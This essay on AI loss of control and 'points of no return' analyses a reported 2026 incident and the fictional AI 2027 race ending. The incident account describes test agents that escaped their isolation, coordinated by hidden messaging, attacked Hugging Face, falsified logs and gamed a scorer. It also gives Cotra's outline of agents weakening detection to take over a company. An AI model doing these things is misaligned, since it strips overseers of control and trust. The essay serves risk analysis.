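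Thorstad's objection affects how much recovery matters. Suppose that the grid collapse and the takeover would each destroy half a unit of value if people recover, and the whole future if they don't. If the future is worth 5 units, the expected loss is about 0.15 units for the grid collapse, which has a 95 per cent chance of recovery, and about 0.10 for the takeover. Most of the grid collapse's expected loss then comes from the cases where people recover. If the future is worth 1,000 units, the expected losses are about 10 and 19 units, and almost all of both comes from the cases where people don't recover. Counting just the unrecoverable outcomes is therefore a reasonable shortcut only if the future is likely to be long.

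### Giving future people less weight

Some people object that people who don't yet exist should count for less. If each of the 100 trillion future people in the earlier example counted for a thousandth of a person alive today, together they would still count for as much as 100 billion people now. A discount that grows with time has a much larger effect. If the weight of each year's births falls by 1 per cent a year, a million years of births count for about as much as the first hundred years would without a discount, or some 10 billion people.

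Other views give no weight to creating people. Greaves mentions "person-affecting" approaches to population ethics, under which it is less clear how bad extinction would be beyond the harm to those who die. If only people alive today matter, a 2 per cent chance of a takeover that kills all 8 billion of them means 160 million expected deaths, the same as a 20 per cent chance of a grid collapse that kills a tenth of them. Whether humanity recovers afterwards matters only to the extent that it affects today's survivors.

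Greaves also notes that some people would consider early human extinction good on balance, because humans do so much harm to other species. But she thinks those who doubt that extinction is enormously bad would probably still regard some lasting outcomes, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime, as existential catastrophes. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, for example, has a strong reason to distinguish a cruel regime that lasts ten years from one that lasts forever.

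### Recoverable disasters that make later ones more likely

The sum can also underrate disasters that people recover from, because a society that has rebuilt may still be more vulnerable to the next shock. Suppose that in the 95 per cent of cases where humanity rebuilds after the grid collapse, the damage raises the chance of a later, unrecoverable catastrophe by 10 percentage points. This would add 1.9 points to the grid collapse's existential risk, raising its total from 1.0 to 2.9, above the takeover's 1.9.

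Carlsmith describes one way this could happen with AI. A misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment because it would be caught if it tried to seize power. If other AI systems then disrupted society badly enough, the misaligned system would be less likely to be caught and might try. People might then lose control because of the earlier failures, even if they repaired the damage from them.

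A disaster can also make later ones less likely if it persuades people to take precautions. If the grid collapse lowered later existential risk by 5 points in the cases where people recovered, the benefit would be 0.95 points, almost cancelling the original 1.0. Carlsmith expects some such warnings but thinks relying on them would be too optimistic. More capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. People can also understand a problem for decades without solving it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse.

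An analyst can include both effects by estimating total existential risk with and without the disaster, then multiplying the difference by the disaster's probability. If the grid collapse has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would raise total risk from 8 to 20 per cent, it adds 2.4 percentage points. The difference should include only the danger that the collapse causes, not existing danger that it reveals.

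## Judging two scenarios from start to finish

An analyst can judge a scenario, forecast or incident by answering eight questions in order.

1. What do people lose, and how hard is the harm to stop?
2. What would count as recovery?
3. Which test applies: whether recovery is possible, how likely it is, or how much a decision can still change?
4. What cut-off does the test use?
5. Whose action counts?
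6. Is the answer a date or an interval?
7. Which model of the loss fits, if any?
8. How much does the case add to existential risk?

The rest of this section answers these questions for a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and for a fictional AI takeover. In both cases, recovery means that humans regain control of the AI systems. The cut-offs are a 5 per cent chance of recovery and 5 percentage points of leverage.

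### What the agents took from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the attack came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

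According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing system. They took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private data, including a large file from a user's account. They placed some of what they took in public datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models and datasets that its users rely on.

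Nothing in these accounts suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion, the level at which Stix and colleagues' bounded loss of control begins, so in financial terms the attack was only a deviation. But it was harder to stop than that label suggests. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the intruder spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path.

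### Who stopped the attack and what they restored

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, closed the weaknesses they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it told the public about the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected.

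OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and connected the two incidents on 20 July. By then, agents had spent almost another week working against OpenAI's own network and had gained administrator access to a research cluster. The company stopped the evaluation and began rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July it had shut down all known work involving that family of research models and locked away their weights, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

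Hugging Face lost control of part of its systems for about two and a half days, while OpenAI lacked control of its agents for at least 12 days, from 8 to 20 July.

Both companies recovered in most respects. The harm stopped, humans regained control, and the companies rebuilt what the agents had damaged. But nobody can make copied code and data secret again. A company can replace a stolen password, but once a file has been on a public site, the company can't be sure that every copy is gone.

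Outsiders can only partly confirm the recovery. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings, but METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or repairs. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The cases it noticed were small tests, and it couldn't rule out larger ones that were better hidden.

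### Why the attack was not a point of no return

Recovery was possible throughout, because OpenAI could have ended the evaluation and switched off the models at any time, and Hugging Face could have taken its servers offline. Nobody has published an estimate of the best-response chance for the incident, but it must have been close to 100 per cent. The expected chance was probably high too, since both companies had security teams and strong reasons to act once they noticed.

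Humanity therefore had little leverage, but only because people were already likely to regain control. Among the individual actors, OpenAI could do the most because it was running the agents. Hugging Face could protect its own servers but couldn't shut down the agents.

The attack met the EU's description of loss of control but not the International AI Safety Report's glossary definition, because humans had a clear path to regaining control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says models are approaching capabilities that could allow "real loss of control".

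Exact dates are appropriate for this case because logs record when the agents gained and lost access. The case can be described well enough as a contest between agents opening routes and defenders closing them, without a tipping-point model. The defenders won once they closed routes faster than the agents could open new ones.

Because humans regained control, the attack directly added almost nothing to existential risk. It may have slightly lowered the risk of later incidents by prompting OpenAI to pause some training and monitor its agents more closely. Forecasters may also have learned from it that the risk was already higher than they thought.

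### What the attack shows about recovering from a larger one

The attack followed a failed recovery. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services, security staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. Another OpenAI team had seen signs of both activities in late May, but the people leading the July response didn't understand how important the messages were.

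Shutting down one group of agents also didn't remove everything they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. After a larger incident, people would have to search for leftover material as well as running copies, and keep other AI systems away from that material.

Part of Hugging Face's success may have been luck. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped running around the start of 12 July, including all the central coordinators it had identified, and it doesn't know why. The attack slowed considerably before Hugging Face cut off access the next day. If those agents had kept running, the attack might have lasted longer or done more damage.

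Hugging Face also needed help from another AI system to analyse the attack. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Defenders can count on such help only if they have access to a suitable model before an attack and can trust it.

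The agents' goals also made recovery easier. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents had wanted to steal the test solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face drawing the same conclusion. METR later found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Neither goal gave them much reason to keep Hugging Face's servers once the test was over. They were also trying to fool the scorer, not the people who might have switched them off.

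Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks future agents could be much harder to remove. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she describes how agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and recruit each new model the company builds. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could come to control it, and eventually seize power from governments that depended on their systems. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, and considers the rest plausible.

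Cotra also writes that the attack feels "more than 50%" of the way from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full takeover. This is a judgement about how far the agents' behaviour has changed, not an estimate of the probability of takeover.

Some evidence points the other way. A few agents refused to take part, and others interfered with each other. OpenAI found that agents in the same test were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT service. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this attack, so the result is better evidence about a repeat of this attack than about an unfamiliar one by agents hiding from people. Uuk and colleagues warn that people may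 be unable to detect the most severe incidents or trace them to their source.

### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company. In September 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's safety staff find evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and someone leaks their memo about it to the press. In October a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only about two months behind.

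The story has two endings. In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running after some quick retraining that makes the warning signs disappear. The main events after that are:

- In late 2027 Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins the trust of the company's leaders and of government officials.
- In 2028 Agent-5 spreads through the government and the economy, and robots begin building factories in special economic zones.
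- In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace deal and design a joint successor that secretly serves them instead of people.
- In 2030 the joint system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Until 2030, the most important thing people lose is influence, and many of them grow richer while it happens. Stopping the killing in 2030 wouldn't be enough for recovery if the AI systems stayed in charge.

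The story gives no probabilities, so the dates in the table are judgements about its events.

| Test | Whose action counts | Point of no return | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Everyone, acting as they are likely to | October 2027 | The committee keeps Agent-4 running |
| Decision | OpenBrain alone | End of 2027 | Agent-5 does the company's research and has its leaders' trust |
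| Decision | The US government alone | During 2028 | Officials depend on Agent-5, and China has a similar system |
| Decision | All humans together | 2028 to 2029 | Robots can increasingly do without human workers |
| Feasibility | All humans together | 2028 to 2029 | The same |

Before the committee's decision, humans still have a reasonable chance of staying in control. In the other ending, the committee slows down and humans, or at least a small group of them, do stay in control. After the decision to continue, the people best placed to stop Agent-4 have seen the evidence and dismissed it, so the expected chance could plausibly fall below 5 per cent. Someone who thinks new evidence would probably have emerged might put the chance at 10 per cent in October and date the point of no return a month or two later.

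OpenBrain could still reverse its decision in November. In practice, it loses that option once its staff can check Agent-5's claims only by asking other copies of Agent-5. The US government can still cut the power to the company's data centres after that, but this wouldn't stop the Chinese system, which is also misaligned.

If all humans cooperated, they could shut down the data centres in both countries. This gets harder as robots take over the work of building and maintaining the machines, so the feasibility date, after which a shutdown would no longer be possible, is better given as an interval. That interval depends on how capable Agent-5 is assumed to be. If it could defeat a worldwide shutdown without robots, for instance by releasing biological weapons early, the feasibility date could be as early as the end of 2027.

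The table leaves out people working to reduce AI risk, whom Kokotajlo had in mind when he first defined the point of no return. In the story, OpenBrain's safety staff had found the evidence, and the public had read their memo. The staff had little left to try once the committee decided to continue, so their point of no return probably came in October 2027, more than two years before the mass killing.

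A disempowerment spiral is the best model for the race ending. Each time people trust Agent-5 with more work, fewer of them can notice a problem or do anything about it. The worked equation for human influence fits less well, because Agent-5 plans around people's attempts to respond.

A story this detailed is unlikely to come true exactly, so an analyst who includes it in an estimate of existential risk should use the probability of the general kind of event it describes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some company keeps using a powerful system despite similar evidence. Suppose also that the system is trying to take over in half of those cases, and that humans then fail to regain control 95 per cent of the time. If permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, this adds about 4.8 percentage points to the estimate.

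### Whether clearing Agent-4 was the point of no return

In an online discussion, one reader proposed that the point of no return comes when even the people in power can no longer discover that an AI system is misaligned, or can no longer act on the discovery. The reader thought this happens in the race ending when Agent-4 is declared innocent.

The proposal gives the same date as the probability test. That date is too early under the feasibility test, because the committee could have reopened the case in November and switched off Agent-4. The reader wrote about what people *can* do, but the date makes sense only as a claim about what they were likely to do.

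The reader added that if nobody had caught Agent-4, the point of no return would have come earlier, when OpenBrain made the decisions that let the system become misaligned without anyone noticing. One such decision would be devoting too little computing power to safety checks.

But the most damaging decision can come before the point of no return. Suppose that cutting back on checks lowered the chance of catching Agent-4 in time from 60 to 20 per cent, and that humans would keep control only if they caught it. Twenty per cent is still well above the 5 per cent cut-off, so the point of no return would come later, perhaps when Agent-4 finished its successor without being caught. Under a test based on lost expected value, the earlier decision could count as the point of no return, because it cut the chance of keeping control by two thirds. Because we know from the story that nobody caught Agent-4,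 the earlier date looks more certain than it would have at the time.

The reader applied the same reasoning to the slower ending, in which OpenBrain builds a series of safer models. If one of them, Safer-3, were secretly misaligned and designed its successor to follow Safer-3's agenda, humans would have passed a point of no return there too. To the committee, this version could look exactly like the one where everything goes well. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the slower ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

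### Common mistakes

The two cases show why severity shouldn't be mistaken for permanence. The break-in at Hugging Face by hundreds of agents would have looked like an emergency to anyone watching, but humans were never close to losing control for good. In the race ending, people living through 2028 would see rising wealth and helpful AI advisers while the last chances to regain control were disappearing. An analyst who placed the point of no return where the damage was greatest would choose 2030, when it was already too late by every test in the table.

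It is also a mistake not to say which actor a judgment applies to. "The incident was contained on 13 July" is true of Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI's agents were active for another week. In the race ending, "it was too late by the end of 2027" may be true of OpenBrain, but a government that thought it was also too late to act might waste the months when it still could.

People can also change tests midway without noticing. For example, an analyst might use the probability test to date the point of no return in the race ending to October 2027, because recovery had become unlikely by then. The analyst might then reject a plan for a joint shutdown in early 2028 because "the point of no return has passed". That treats recovery as impossible, but the plan might still work if both governments agreed to it.

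Finally, a successful recovery doesn't prove that recovery was likely. Suppose that, before the attack on Hugging Face, a forecaster thought two containment rates equally likely for such incidents, 95 per cent and 50 per cent. Seeing this one contained should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 66 per cent, and the estimated chance of containing the next one from 72.5 to about 79 per cent. The increase should be smaller if people tend not to hear about the incidents that nobody contains. The new estimate applies only to similar incidents, with agents that have narrow goals and run on computers their developer can switch off.
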